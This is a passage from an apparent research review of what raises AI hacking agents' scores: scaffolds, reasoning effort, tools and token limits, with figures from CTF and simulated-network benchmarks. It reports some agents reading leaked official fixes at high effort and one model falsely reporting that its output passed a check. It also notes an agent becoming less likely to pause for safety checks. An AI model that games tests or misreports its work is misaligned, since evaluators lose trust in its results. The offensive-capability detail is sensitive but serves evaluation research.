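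The competing scaffolds may have been weak too. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, two general coding agents with short prompts scored 72 and 69 out of 130, while VulnBot scored 27 and a modified version of the original PentestGPT scored 18. PentestGPT v2's 27-point lead on XBOW may therefore be partly due to weak competitors. The lead also combines the effects of tools and planning, because each competitor kept its own way of operating tools.

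### Whether tools really add nothing on the network

The developers added the components in only one order, starting with the tool layer. They tested four of the eight possible combinations, too few to calculate the tool layer's average contribution over all orders. They argue that an agent with good planning and inadequate tools reasons well but cannot carry out its attacks. If so, the tool layer may help a great deal on the network once the agent has search and memory. Removing only the tool layer from the full agent would test this.

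In the factorial experiment on question answering, Liu looked at how a component's effect on the score rose as other components were added. In 18 of the 20 largest rises, the component lowered the score in a smaller set but raised it in a larger one.

The score is also coarse, because each of the five hosts is worth 20%. Better tools might have brought the agent much closer to a third host without changing its score. The gains from search and memory are just as uncertain, because each was a single host on one simulated network. However, the full agent took the same four hosts in all three trials, so its score is unlikely to be luck.

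The tool layer also includes the reference library, so it is unclear how much of the 14-point gain on XBOW came from the tools themselves. Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge bases from six other scaffolds, and four of the scores went up. The largest rise was from 42 to 57, in a scaffold whose password examples had kept the agent from finding the right login. The other five scores changed by 1 to 7 points, which may be due to chance, since one success on a hard challenge is worth 5 points.

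PentestGPT v2's library may work better than these because its scaffold inserts references automatically. Most of the agents Peng and colleagues studied had to request them and rarely did. The library may have contributed part of the 14-point gain, or it may have hurt performance, in which case the tools alone would have added more than 14 points.

### The surprising gain from memory on short tasks

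The external memory added 8 points on XBOW, where the median run had only 12 model calls. An agent has little to forget in such a short run. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) tested extra memory directly by giving two other versions of PentestGPT a store of notes on what they had already explored. The newer version, with Claude Opus 4.8, solved all three of its target machines in every trial, with or without the notes. On one machine, it averaged 9.0 planning decisions with the notes and 9.3 without, at almost exactly the same cost.

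Lovelace and colleagues explain that the agent never repeated a search after losing track of an earlier finding, so the notes had nothing to fix. Their result does not contradict the gain in PentestGPT v2, since their agent already kept a database and the notes were a second memory. But it suggests that preventing forgetting does not fully explain an 8-point gain on short challenges. A few unusually long challenges may account for some of the gain. PentestGPT v2's memory also changes what the model reads at each step, and a shorter, more relevant prompt could help even an agent that has forgotten nothing.

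Part of the gain may also come from how the developers reported their scores. They describe 85% as the best of three trials, which averaged 83%, but the caption of their main results table says its figures are averages. If the 77% in the preceding row is an average, the memory added 6 points rather than 8. "Best of three" probably means the best single round, rather than counting a task as solved if any round solved it, which would have raised Codex's score from 79.8% to 88.5% with only two rounds. For machines and hosts, the developers again say they report the best of three, while the caption says averages.

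### What the experiment leaves open about run length

The developers did not vary the run limit, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of longer runs from that of better planning. On XBOW, however, longer runs do not explain PentestGPT v2's higher score, because it made a median of 12 calls, compared with an average of 15.6 for the other scaffolds. On the network, it made 18% more calls than the others and compromised twice as many hosts as the best of them.

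In the network test, the full agent identified the attack it needed for the fifth host but could not carry it out within its token limit. A higher limit might have raised its score from four hosts to five, and might also have helped the agents without search or memory.

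## How much does more reasoning before each action help?

In the PentestGPT v2 experiment, thinking raised the average score on short web challenges by 7.5 percentage points. Other direct tests on security tasks have found gains from slight to about 14 points. Extra reasoning sometimes reduces the number of actions an agent takes and sometimes increases it.

### How evaluators set reasoning effort

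A token allowance limits how much a model may write per call, but a named effort level such as low, medium or high does not, so the same label can mean different amounts of reasoning in different models. In a test reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra used fewer reasoning tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at every matched setting above zero.

The highest settings may also change more than the amount of reasoning. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-5.6* that the model family has a "Max" thinking level and, above it, an "Ultra" setting that lets the model start sub-agents. Comparing Ultra with a lower level would measure the combined effect of extra agents and extra reasoning.

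Reasoning could help an agent succeed more often or in fewer attempts, and the run limit determines which benefit an evaluator sees. Suppose one of ten possible attacks works on a target. An agent that tries them in random order needs 5.5 attempts on average. If reasoning first rules out eight of the nine wrong ones, it needs 1.5. With a generous limit, both agents succeed and reasoning only saves attempts. If the limit allows three attempts, the first agent succeeds 30% of the time and the second always does. If none of the ten attacks works, reasoning helps only if it leads the agent to a different attack.

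### Tests that changed only the effort

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has the largest comparison of thinking and non-thinking modes on security tasks. In this benchmark, an agent receives a program's source code and a short description of a known flaw, and must construct an input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one. Wang and colleagues tested four models on 300 of the 1,507 tasks, with thinking on and off. The cap was 100 turns in both modes, and the extra reasoning did not use up any of them.

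GPT-5 solved 7.7% of the tasks with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. This difference of 43 tasks is far too large to be due to chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B improved only modestly with more reasoning.

The unequal settings may explain part of this contrast. The two Claude models could think for at most 2,048 tokens per call, an eighth of what McFadyen and colleagues allowed. GPT-5 also started from an unusually low score. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9% of the full benchmark without thinking, only about 4 points less than GPT-5 with high reasoning. Much of GPT-5's gain may therefore just make up for its poor performance at the starting setting.

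These models are also far behind current ones. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 passes 85.3% of the benchmark, or 78.8% when only inputs that trigger the intended flaw count.

A more recent paper, *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), tests three effort levels. It gave GLM-5.1, an older model in the same family, 60 tasks based on real programs. Each task names a decision point deep in the code, and the agent must write an input that makes the program take a particular branch there. In one mode the agent can check how close each input came, and in the other it gets no feedback. Each attempt could last up to 24 hours, so slower thinking was unlikely to make the agent run out of time.

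| Effort | Reached the right function, with feedback | Passed, with feedback | Reached the right function, no feedback | Passed, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 47 | 15 | 34 | 4 |
| Medium | 50 | 17 | 33 | 2 |
| High | 46 | 23 | 37 | 11 |

High effort hardly changed how often the agent reached the right function. But among the runs that reached it, the share that passed rose from 32% to 50% with feedback and from 12% to 30% without feedback. The agent tried each task only once at each setting, so the gain of eight tasks with feedback could by itself be due to chance. The similar gain without feedback makes a real benefit more likely. Medium effort was not clearly better than low.

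In the table, high effort alone raises the number of passes from 4 to 11, and feedback alone raises it to 15. If these gains added together, the agent would get 22 passes with both. It got 23, so there is little sign here that effort and feedback interact. Being able to test an input added four more passes than reasoning harder about it, although that difference could be chance.

García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, found that failures often come at the same late stage. They ran small models 360 times on ten CyberGym tasks. In almost every run they examined, including failed ones, the agent named the vulnerable function and stated the correct hypothesis, but in the failed runs it did not turn that hypothesis into a working input. They did not vary reasoning effort, but their finding suggests that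 more reasoning about the flaw itself would rarely have rescued these runs. Reasoning about the exact input might have, as it seems to have done for GLM-5.1.

### Effort curves and the shortage of tests on networks

Developers have begun to publish results at several effort levels. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots success against output tokens, instead of reporting single scores, for two benchmarks in which agents find or exploit software flaws. Output tokens are everything the model writes, including commands as well as reasoning, so a rising curve could reflect more turns as well as more reasoning per turn.

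OpenAI tested the capabilities of an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 at maximum reasoning effort to estimate the upper limit of what the model can do. The scores are useful for judging risk, but they do not show how much the reasoning effort contributed.

Few experiments have directly tested reasoning effort on simulated networks. In the PentestGPT v2 experiment, thinking increased the number of hosts compromised by about half a host, out of five. This result from one small network is weak evidence of how effort would affect a range with 32 linked steps, such as AISI's The Last Ones.

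### Whether reasoning saves actions

In an early experiment reported in *RedTeamLLM*, Challita and Parrend (2025) measured their agent's progress and counted its actions. The agent used GPT-4o, which does not think at length before answering, on five practice machines rated "easy". They added a reasoning stage, in which one session of the model analysed each result and planned the next step, and another session then issued the command. They ran the agent on each machine five times with this stage and five times without it.

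With the stage, the agent used 37% to 68% fewer commands on four of the five machines. On the fifth, it used 291% more and got slightly further. In its best of five runs, the agent got further with the stage than without it on four machines. On two of those, it completed four steps of the reference solution instead of one.

Running fewer commands did not always reduce the number of model calls. The reasoning and acting sessions made similar numbers of calls, so each command took about two. If an agent without the reasoning stage needs one call per command, a 37% drop in commands still raises total calls by about a quarter, while a 68% drop lowers them by about a third.

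Challita and Parrend also observed that, without the reasoning stage, the agent regularly stopped to ask for permission. With it, the acting session received the plan as though it had written the plan itself, which made it less likely to pause for safety checks. Some of the progress may therefore have come from fewer interruptions rather than better choices. This could also explain the result on the fifth machine, since an agent that stops early issues few commands. Five runs per condition are too few to tell, and the best of five is a noisy measure.

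Later tests outside security also give mixed results. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which tests how agents search for the right tool, supports the idea that reasoning prevents wasted actions, since higher effort reduced failed searches. In a harder version of the test, the share of episodes in which Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all five tasks rose from 10% to 90%, while its token use barely changed. In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 used more tokens per solved task at low effort (13,274) than at high effort (11,652).

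By contrast, *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found that an agent can take many more actions at higher effort. It tested Anthropic's Opus 5 on two programming tasks, after checking that all five effort settings reached the model. On one task, the agent took 9 turns at the lowest setting and 31 at the highest, and the cost rose from $1.00 to $4.79. The agent got full marks at every setting, so the task was too easy to show any benefit from higher effort. On the other task, the agent took fewer turns at high effort (46) than at low effort (65).

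The more expensive runs show how extra reasoning could lower a score under a tight budget. Milner and colleagues limited each CTF attempt to $3, and under that limit, runs at the two highest settings would probably have run out of money on a task that Opus 5 could finish for $1.

### Reasoning at run time and training to reason

Comparing a reasoning model with an older model cannot isolate the effect of thinking before acting, because the developer has also changed the training. OpenAI trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. OpenAI says the models learn through this training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. These habits could improve an agent's commands even when it writes little reasoning.

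*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) tested three OpenAI models on 85 challenges from InterCode-CTF, a high-school-level benchmark, with one attempt of up to ten actions per challenge. The early reasoning model o1-preview solved 49, GPT-4 solved 40 and GPT-4o solved 26.

o1-preview's 9-challenge lead over GPT-4 can't be credited to reasoning, because it could be chance and the two models differ in many other ways. GPT-4 beat GPT-4o by 14 challenges, though neither was a reasoning model, so differences other than reasoning can produce a larger gap.

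Turtayev and colleagues also got much better results from GPT-4o by prompting it to write a thought before each command. That agent solved 83% of the challenges, but it also had better tools and a fuller record of its earlier commands. Their best agent, which used GPT-4o for thoughts and commands and o1-preview for one planning step, solved 81 challenges within five attempts each. The agent solved 79 when GPT-4o wrote the plan instead, and 78 with no plan. With so few challenges left to solve, the experiment could not have shown a large benefit from better planning.

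Problems unrelated to reasoning can also lower a reasoning model's score. In the main CyberGym comparison, o4-mini used medium reasoning effort while most other models used no reasoning, yet it solved only about 2.5% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues found that it often asked the user for confirmation and ended the run too early.

Turning thinking off does not recreate an older model either. A model that has learned to rely on written reasoning may do unusually badly without it, as GPT-5 perhaps did on CyberGym. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing any reasoning. On competition mathematics with no written reasoning, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes at a 50% success rate, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. But if the result is roughly right, effort settings control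 only part of a model's reasoning, and a new model at low effort may solve problems that an older model could solve only with much more written reasoning.

Results on exploit development support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra took control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far fewer tokens, so longer written reasoning cannot explain its advantage.

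More computation was not enough for Sol to build a complete exploit. Before its release, OpenAI let it research flaws in widely used, well-protected software for days at a time, with many lines of investigation in parallel. Sol found credible leads, but OpenAI mainly blamed its failure on poor judgement about which ones deserved deep work. Astra later built complete exploits against a protected browser and operating system in assessments led by experts, though the set-ups differed, so the comparison is loose.

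### When extra reasoning misleads or hurts

Some apparent gains from effort come from agents finding the answer rather than working it out. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested coding agents in an environment that accidentally contained the official fixes. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at "xhigh", a setting above high. When the evaluators removed the leak, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. CTF agents also take shortcuts, so an effort comparison on public challenges could overstate the benefit of effort too.

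The same study found that higher effort leads agents to check their work more, but doesn't reliably improve the work. On one task, Sol reported in its highest-effort run that its output met a numerical requirement, but the official check rejected that output and passed the one from the low-effort run.

More reasoning can also make a model less accurate. *CaveBench* (2026) asked models 200 questions about physical systems shown in images, changing only the effort from low to high. Sol's accuracy rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, but Gemini's fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol also got worse on one type of apparatus, from 70% to 50%, though on only ten episodes. These drops may occur because a model notices more details at high effort, misinterprets some of them and then reasons from the mistake. A hacking agent is less likely to have this problem when it can test a guess with a quick command.

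Slow reasoning is most likely to hurt when the situation changes while the model thinks. *LOLPlay* (2026) tested agents in the real-time video game League of Legends. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at low effort, 9 at medium and 6 at high, while its response time more than doubled between low and high. A drop of three tasks could be chance, but none of the three models tested completed more tasks at higher effort. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, so an agent there loses little by thinking slowly. In a real attack, the same delay could give active defenders time to cut off the agent's access and stop it.

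## How much do tools help, and on which tasks?

In the PentestGPT v2 experiment, better tools raised the score on short web challenges by 14 points but made no measurable difference on the network. Other experiments have found much larger gains and small losses. The largest gains come when a model is first able to run code, and when it is given ready-made actions for technical work it cannot yet do reliably. Newer models have begun to manage without such actions.

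### What each level of tool access does for the model

Some early systems had no tools. The original PentestGPT only produced text, so a person had to run the commands it suggested and report the results (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*). Later systems gave models progressively more tools.

| What the agent has | What the model no longer has to do | What the model still has to do |
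|---|---|---|
| Text only | Nothing | Calculate by writing out each step, and rely on a person to run commands |
| Code execution | Calculate by writing out each step | Write a correct program |
| A command line | Rely on a person to run commands | Choose programs, set their options and install missing ones |
| Interactive programs | Restart a program to try each new input | Decide what to inspect or type next |
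| A stocked security toolkit | Find, install or write common security programs | Know which program to use, and how |
| High-level actions | Work out the individual commands | Decide what to do, and in what order |

Interactive programs need special support from the scaffold. An ordinary command runs to the end and returns its output. A debugger pauses a program so that the user can inspect its memory, then waits for further instructions, so the scaffold must keep the debugger open from one turn to the next. EnIGMA, an early hacking agent, had interactive tools like this. Iordache (2026), in *Measuring LLM Tool-Use Efficiency in Cryptographic Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, cites EnIGMA as evidence that tools raise success rates, but adds that models with tools still lose track of context and invent tool output.

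An agent with "only a command line" may still have a large toolkit. The scaffold in *Cochise* (2026) does little more than run commands and return their output, but it runs them on Kali Linux, which comes with many security programs. A similar machine in *AgentCyberRange* (2026) also has programs for routing traffic through a compromised computer, and the agent can install more.

### Running code

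Iordache tested three levels of tool access on 15 cryptography CTFs, with three attempts per model at each level. At the lowest level, the model could only read the challenge files and reason in text. The middle level added Python with its standard library, and the highest let the model install any package or program from the internet. Each attempt could last up to 300 seconds and 25 turns.

| Model | Text only | Python | Python and installable tools |
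|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 45 | 18 of 45 | 11 of 45 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 of 45 | 18 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | 2 of 45 | 22 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| All three | 7 of 135 (5.2%) | 58 of 135 (43.0%) | 53 of 135 (39.3%) |

Access to Python raised the overall success rate by 38 percentage points. On challenges involving RSA, a widely used form of encryption, the rate rose from zero to 57%. Breaking a weak RSA key requires exact arithmetic on very large numbers, and one wrong digit ruins the answer. Iordache concludes that the models often identified the right attack but could not do the calculation in text.

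The gain would probably be smaller on a more typical set, because Iordache mostly chose challenges where tools seemed likely to help. Even within this set, Python was not always necessary or sufficient. Haiku solved a simple substitution cipher in all three text-only attempts. No model solved any of the three challenges on stream ciphers and hash functions at any level.

Installable tools had mixed effects. On one RSA challenge, successes rose from 1 to 8 of 9 attempts because the agents could install a mathematics library with a function for finding prime numbers. On the other six RSA challenges, successes fell from 35 to 26 of 54 attempts. The agents lost time on failed installations, and on challenges they solved both with and without installable tools, successful attempts took 20% longer with them.

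Iordache suggests that a model needs a certain level of reasoning ability before extra tools help it. The evidence is weak, because the reasoning model gained only two successes and Haiku's loss of seven could also be chance. The time limit may have mattered more, since 75 of the 77 failures with Python were timeouts, as were 68 of the 82 with installable tools. With more time, the agents might have recovered from failed installations and benefited from the extra tools.

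Code execution does little for a model that chooses the wrong method. In *Can Large Language Models reason?*, Taneva (2026) gave Qwen3 32B, a small open-weight model, a few challenges from the same benchmark. It solved none of them, with or without Python and specialised mathematics software. One was the substitution cipher that Haiku had solved in text, an English message written in Greek letters. Qwen recognised the type of cipher but kept trying to use an online translation service that it could not reach. Some of its other failures came from badly formatted tool calls, so not all of its failures show poor reasoning.

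### A stocked toolkit

*Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (2026) is the broadest test of a security toolkit. It ran ten models from seven providers on all 200 NYU CTF Bench challenges, with a planner agent dividing up each problem and executor agents working on the parts. Agents on a Kali Linux system with over 100 security programs scored 9.5 percentage points higher (equivalent to 19 of the 200 challenges) than agents on Ubuntu, a general-purpose version of Linux.

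Claude Opus 4.5 solved 59% of the challenges and Gemini 3 Pro, the second-best model, solved 52%. Switching from Ubuntu to Kali therefore helped slightly more than switching from the second-best model to the best. Published solutions to these old challenges may have inflated all the scores, but there is no obvious reason why they would have inflated the scores on Kali more.

A preinstalled toolkit spares an agent the work that slowed the agent in Iordache's experiment. This may be why Kali helped while installable tools did not, although the two experiments used different tasks and models. So part of the 9.5-point gain may come from saved time rather than new ability, since an agent on Ubuntu could make up some of the difference by writing or installing what it needs.

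Extra guidance often lowered scores on well-equipped machines. The study tried two kinds of guidance, automatic prompting, in which another agent writes the opening prompt for each challenge, and tips for each category of challenge. General tips may steer an agent towards a method that does not fit the target, as password examples did in one scaffold that Peng and colleagues tested. Using different models as planner and executor brought no meaningful benefit, and pairing a stronger model with a weaker one consistently did worse than using the same model in both roles.

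The scores partly reflect how well each model works with the scaffold's tools and interfaces. On *Cyber Model Arena*, a benchmark by the security company Wiz, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 42% in a scaffold built with Google's development kit and 59.3% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Gemini 4 Argon scored about 77% in each of two Google scaffolds. Sonnet may have scored 17 points higher in Claude Code because Claude Code has better tools, or because Anthropic develops the two to work together.

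Models perform very differently even when given a well-equipped machine. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) gave ten models a Kali machine and measured the share of intermediate checkpoints they reached on ten CTFs. The best, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, averaged 35%, and the weakest averaged 5%.

### High-level actions on networks

Tools have made the biggest difference on networks of dozens of computers. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) introduced a toolkit with five high-level actions: scan a network, move to another computer, gain higher privileges, search for information and copy data out. The model writes a short program that calls these actions, and conventional software turns the calls into specific commands. When the program calls the action for moving to another computer, for example, the software looks for a known flaw on that computer and runs a matching attack from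 a library. The toolkit also keeps a database of what the agent has found and a map of possible routes through the network.

Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University published the first results, in which models with Incalmo fully compromised five of ten simulated networks and partly compromised four others. Without it, only Claude Sonnet 3.5 got anything, a single file from one network. Singer and colleagues later ran Claude Sonnet 4 on 40 networks of 22 to 50 computers. It reached at least one important target on 37 of them with Incalmo, and on 3 with a command line and a prompt written with an expert's help.

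This measure is generous, since reaching one target in any of five attempts counts as a success. Incalmo reached every target on only 9 of the 40 networks. But the agent with the command line did far worse by this stricter measure too, and never reached more than 24% of the targets on any network.

Singer and colleagues read the logs of the command-line agent on ten of the networks, with several models. Depending on the model and network, 47% to 90% of the agent's tasks, such as trying to exploit services with no usable flaw, were irrelevant to a successful attack. The agent also carried out 6% to 41% of tasks incorrectly. Incalmo reduces both problems because the model chooses from only five useful actions and reliable software executes them.

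With the full toolkit, each of ten models succeeded on six to nine of these ten networks. When Singer and colleagues removed access to the database and the map, the models succeeded on one to five fewer. When they instead replaced the five high-level actions with 19 narrower ones, such as reading a file or exploiting a specific flaw, no model succeeded on any network. The narrower actions mirrored the library behind the high-level ones, so the models had working attacks but could not combine them.

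That result probably exaggerates the value of high-level actions, because the models could use only the 19 actions on the list. With an unrestricted command line, Sonnet 4 succeeded on two of the same ten networks, so the short list may have prevented attacks the model could otherwise have carried out.

Another experiment tested whether Sonnet 3.5 could do the toolkit's work. Sonnet 3.5 planned the attack as before, but other sessions of the model carried out the actions, with at most ten interactions for each action. The attack failed on all three networks tested when the model took over all five actions, but succeeded on all three when it took over only the movement between computers.

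Incalmo's success also depends on how well its library matches the target. Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers built some of the tools with these test networks in mind, and that real networks would require new ones. The three networks where Sonnet 4 failed with Incalmo all required the agent to scan once from outside and again from inside, where other computers become visible. The scan action was available, but the model did not seem to understand that a second scan from a new position could give different results.

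### Newer models with standard tools

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could attack a minority of these networks without Incalmo (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*). One of the networks recreates the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, in which attackers used a published flaw that the company had not fixed. With only a command line on Kali Linux, Sonnet 4.5 recognised the flaw and wrote a working attack without looking anything up.

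Anthropic also compared runs by different models on the Equifax network. With a command line, Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine, judged the environment too restricted and stopped without scanning the target network. With Incalmo, the same model copied data from all 48 databases. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 3.5 could already plan the attack and mainly lacked technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems on its own.

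However, Incalmo may also have helped with the planning. Its list of five actions includes "scan", which is a strong cue to scan the network, something Sonnet 3.5 never did with the command line. The model's success with the toolkit therefore does not show that it could have planned the attack without such a list.

Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only two of five attempts on the Equifax network, and it made no meaningful progress without the toolkit on five of the nine networks in Anthropic's test. The announcement says that all the simulated personal data was stolen, but the comparison lists only "2+" database files for Sonnet 4.5, so some successful runs may have been incomplete. The improvement was also more gradual than a comparison with Sonnet 3.5 suggests, because Sonnet 4 had already copied one file from the Equifax network using a command line.

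Claude Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in AISI's tests, came out about seven months after Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may therefore no longer need Incalmo on some of the five networks where Sonnet 4.5 made no progress without it.

### Why RAND's retest cannot credit tools alone

Two studies by RAND, a nonprofit research institution, seem to show a very large gain from letting a model run its own commands. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 people, which ended in January 2026. Half of them could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 points for novices and 5 points for technical participants, but the differences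 were generally not statistically significant.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had up to eight hours. The people running Claude Code gave it simple instructions with no meaningful security knowledge, and intervened only minimally, when a process hung.

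The retest changed the model, its access to tools and the role of people. Participants in the trial could already run commands themselves, but Claude Code let the model run them directly, without a person who might misunderstand its advice, mistype a command or give up. Refusals had also slowed the participants. Half of those with AI access met at least one refusal, and 40% of these people needed three or more follow-up requests.

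A smaller flaw in the retest is that one model used progress that another model had already made on a target. At least one of the recorded times and costs is therefore lower than it would have been on a fresh target.

RAND could separate the causes by running Opus 4.1 in Claude Code on the same challenges and by giving new participants Opus 4.6 as a chatbot. If Opus 4.1 solved most of the challenges as an agent, direct access to tools would explain most of the change. If it didn't, and the new participants did much better than the earlier ones, the newer model would be the more likely explanation.

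### Missing abilities or temporary weaknesses

A tool should remain useful as models improve if it supplies an ability they lack, but it should become less useful if it compensates for a weakness that the next model no longer has.

Code execution and a command line mostly let models do things they otherwise couldn't. No model can scan a network by writing text alone, however well it reasons. Exact arithmetic on very large numbers is a less clear case because a model could in principle write out every step, but without Python, the reasoning version of Grok did no better than the others.

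Incalmo's high-level actions seem to compensate for the models' weaknesses, at least where the security flaws are well known. The ten models got similar results with the toolkit, as one would expect if it did most of the difficult work. In early 2025, Incalmo gave Sonnet 3.5 an ability on the Equifax network that Sonnet 4.5 began to show without the toolkit later that year, doing some of the difficult work itself.

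But a toolkit can still be useful to a model that sometimes succeeds without it. Anthropic's comparison on the Equifax network does not include Sonnet 4.5 with Incalmo. If the toolkit let the model succeed nearly every time instead of two times in five, and steal all 48 databases instead of a few files, the gain would still be large. A toolkit also makes cheaper models more capable. Singer and colleagues, who published their code, found that small models with Incalmo did better than larger ones with a command line on nine of the ten networks.

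A stocked toolkit may become more useful as models improve, because the model still has to know which program to use and how. Iordache's strongest model was the only one that gained from installable tools, but it gained only two successes, too few to establish a trend. Many failures also have causes that better tools wouldn't fix. The survey by He and colleagues attributes 19.7% of failures by VulnBot, one of the scaffolds in the PentestGPT v2 experiment, to tool errors. Perfect tools would therefore prevent at most about a fifth of VulnBot's failures, and fewer if some of those runs later failed for another reason.

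## How much do higher step and token limits help?

Some runs fail only because the evaluator stops them too early. Higher limits raised success rates in most of the hacking experiments that tested them, from ten-turn runs in 2024 to runs of 50 million tokens in 2026. But each further gain takes more steps or tokens than the last, and a run that cannot succeed only uses more of them.

### What a higher limit buys

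Suppose an exercise has four stages, each dependent on the one before, and the evaluator stops every run after 100 turns. One agent is working correctly on the last stage when its run ends and needs ten more turns to finish. Another copied a password wrongly at turn 30, noticed at turn 90 and needs time to redo the work. A third has tried two of five ways into the target, and only the fourth works. A limit of 200 turns could let all three succeed.

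This would not enable any of these agents to carry out a deeper attack, because the exercise still has only four stages. A deeper attack usually needs a higher limit, but the agent must also have the skills for every stage. In an attack with eight stages, it must also still have at the eighth what it learned at the first. An agent that cannot do the fifth stage will use its extra turns there.

McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's average progress on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated company network, levelled off before the model reached the limit of 100 million tokens, apparently because it lacked the ability, rather than the tokens, to get further.

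### Early tests with tens of turns

In 2024, Turtayev and colleagues at the research group Palisade first limited their agents to 10 turns on high-school-level capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. The agents often found a flag but had no turns left to submit it, so the researchers raised the limit to 12. They later gave their best agent five attempts at each of 85 challenges. It solved 77 with 10 turns per attempt and 81 with 30. That difference could be due to chance, and the agent often needed only one or two turns.

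They also increased the number of attempts from one to ten while keeping the ten-turn limit. GPT-4 then solved 53 challenges instead of 40, and GPT-4o solved 43 instead of 26. If GPT-4's chance of success had been 47% on every challenge, it would have solved almost all 85 in ten attempts. It still failed on 32, so its chances must have been good on some challenges and close to zero on others, where retrying does little.

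In the Princeton University study *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, between 10 and 30 turns per attempt and between one and ten attempts on three sets of CTFs. More turns and more attempts both raised the success rate significantly, with diminishing returns. The agent often wasted its extra turns by repeating the same command. Long runs also filled the context window, a particular problem for scaffolds that cannot shorten the record of the run.

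The tuning study by Shao and colleagues at New York University says iteration limits affect agents, but it did not vary them. It varied two settings that control how random the model's text is, as well as the cap on how much the model could write per call. Its figures for that cap are inconsistent. According to the main text, GPT-4.1 solved 10 of 50 challenges with the doubled cap, but the category results in the appendix add up to 18 with the doubled cap and 10 with the halved one. For Claude Sonnet 4, the best total in the appendix, 38, came with the doubled cap rather than the default. Doubling the cap may therefore not have hurt performance.

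In one failed run from the same study, a higher turn limit would not have helped if the agent had kept working the same way. The challenge required the agent to work out that a program encoded a chess puzzle. It ran a few basic commands, never examined the program's instructions and used up its planning rounds by repeating itself.

### Fifty million tokens or a thousand turns

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes a much larger test. AISI and Irregular, a company that evaluates the security risks of AI models, each selected some of their own unpublished hacking tasks. They tested models released by the end of November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. To keep runs going beyond the context window, AISI used compaction and Irregular used a similar method.

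The two limits are roughly comparable. With compaction and 2,000 tokens per turn, as in the earlier table of turns per budget, 50 million tokens cover about 700 turns.

A single long run also gives the result for every lower limit. An agent that succeeds after 12 million tokens would have failed with a limit of 10 million and succeeded with one of 20 million. Evaluators can plot success rate against the limit from one set of runs, which avoids chance differences between separate sets. This works only if the agent would behave the same way under a lower limit, which is a reasonable assumption if it does not know the limit.

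Success rates rose with the token limit for both older and newer models, and the newer ones made more use of very long runs. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. That is about six tasks, if AISI used roughly as many as the 71 in the data that McFadyen and colleagues took from it.

The success rates AISI measured rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. Doubling the budget again from 50 million would take 50 million extra tokens per attempt for the same gain, compared with 2 million for the first doubling.

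This pattern must eventually end, since success rates cannot exceed 100%, but the experiment did not reach that point. McFadyen and colleagues report that the CTF curves of all ten models they examined were still rising at 50 million tokens, although their threshold for "still rising" was low, at one percentage point for a tenfold increase in tokens. METR (2026) argues that a score at one fixed level of spending is unsatisfactory when returns do not level off, and that reporting how much the score improves with additional spending can be more useful.

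AISI says it cannot precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. All of its long runs used compaction, so the results show what a higher limit adds to an agent that can already manage a long record. Without compaction, the gain might have been much smaller. But the models gained different amounts with the same type of scaffold, so the ability to use a long run depends at least partly on the model.

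### Where extra budget adds little

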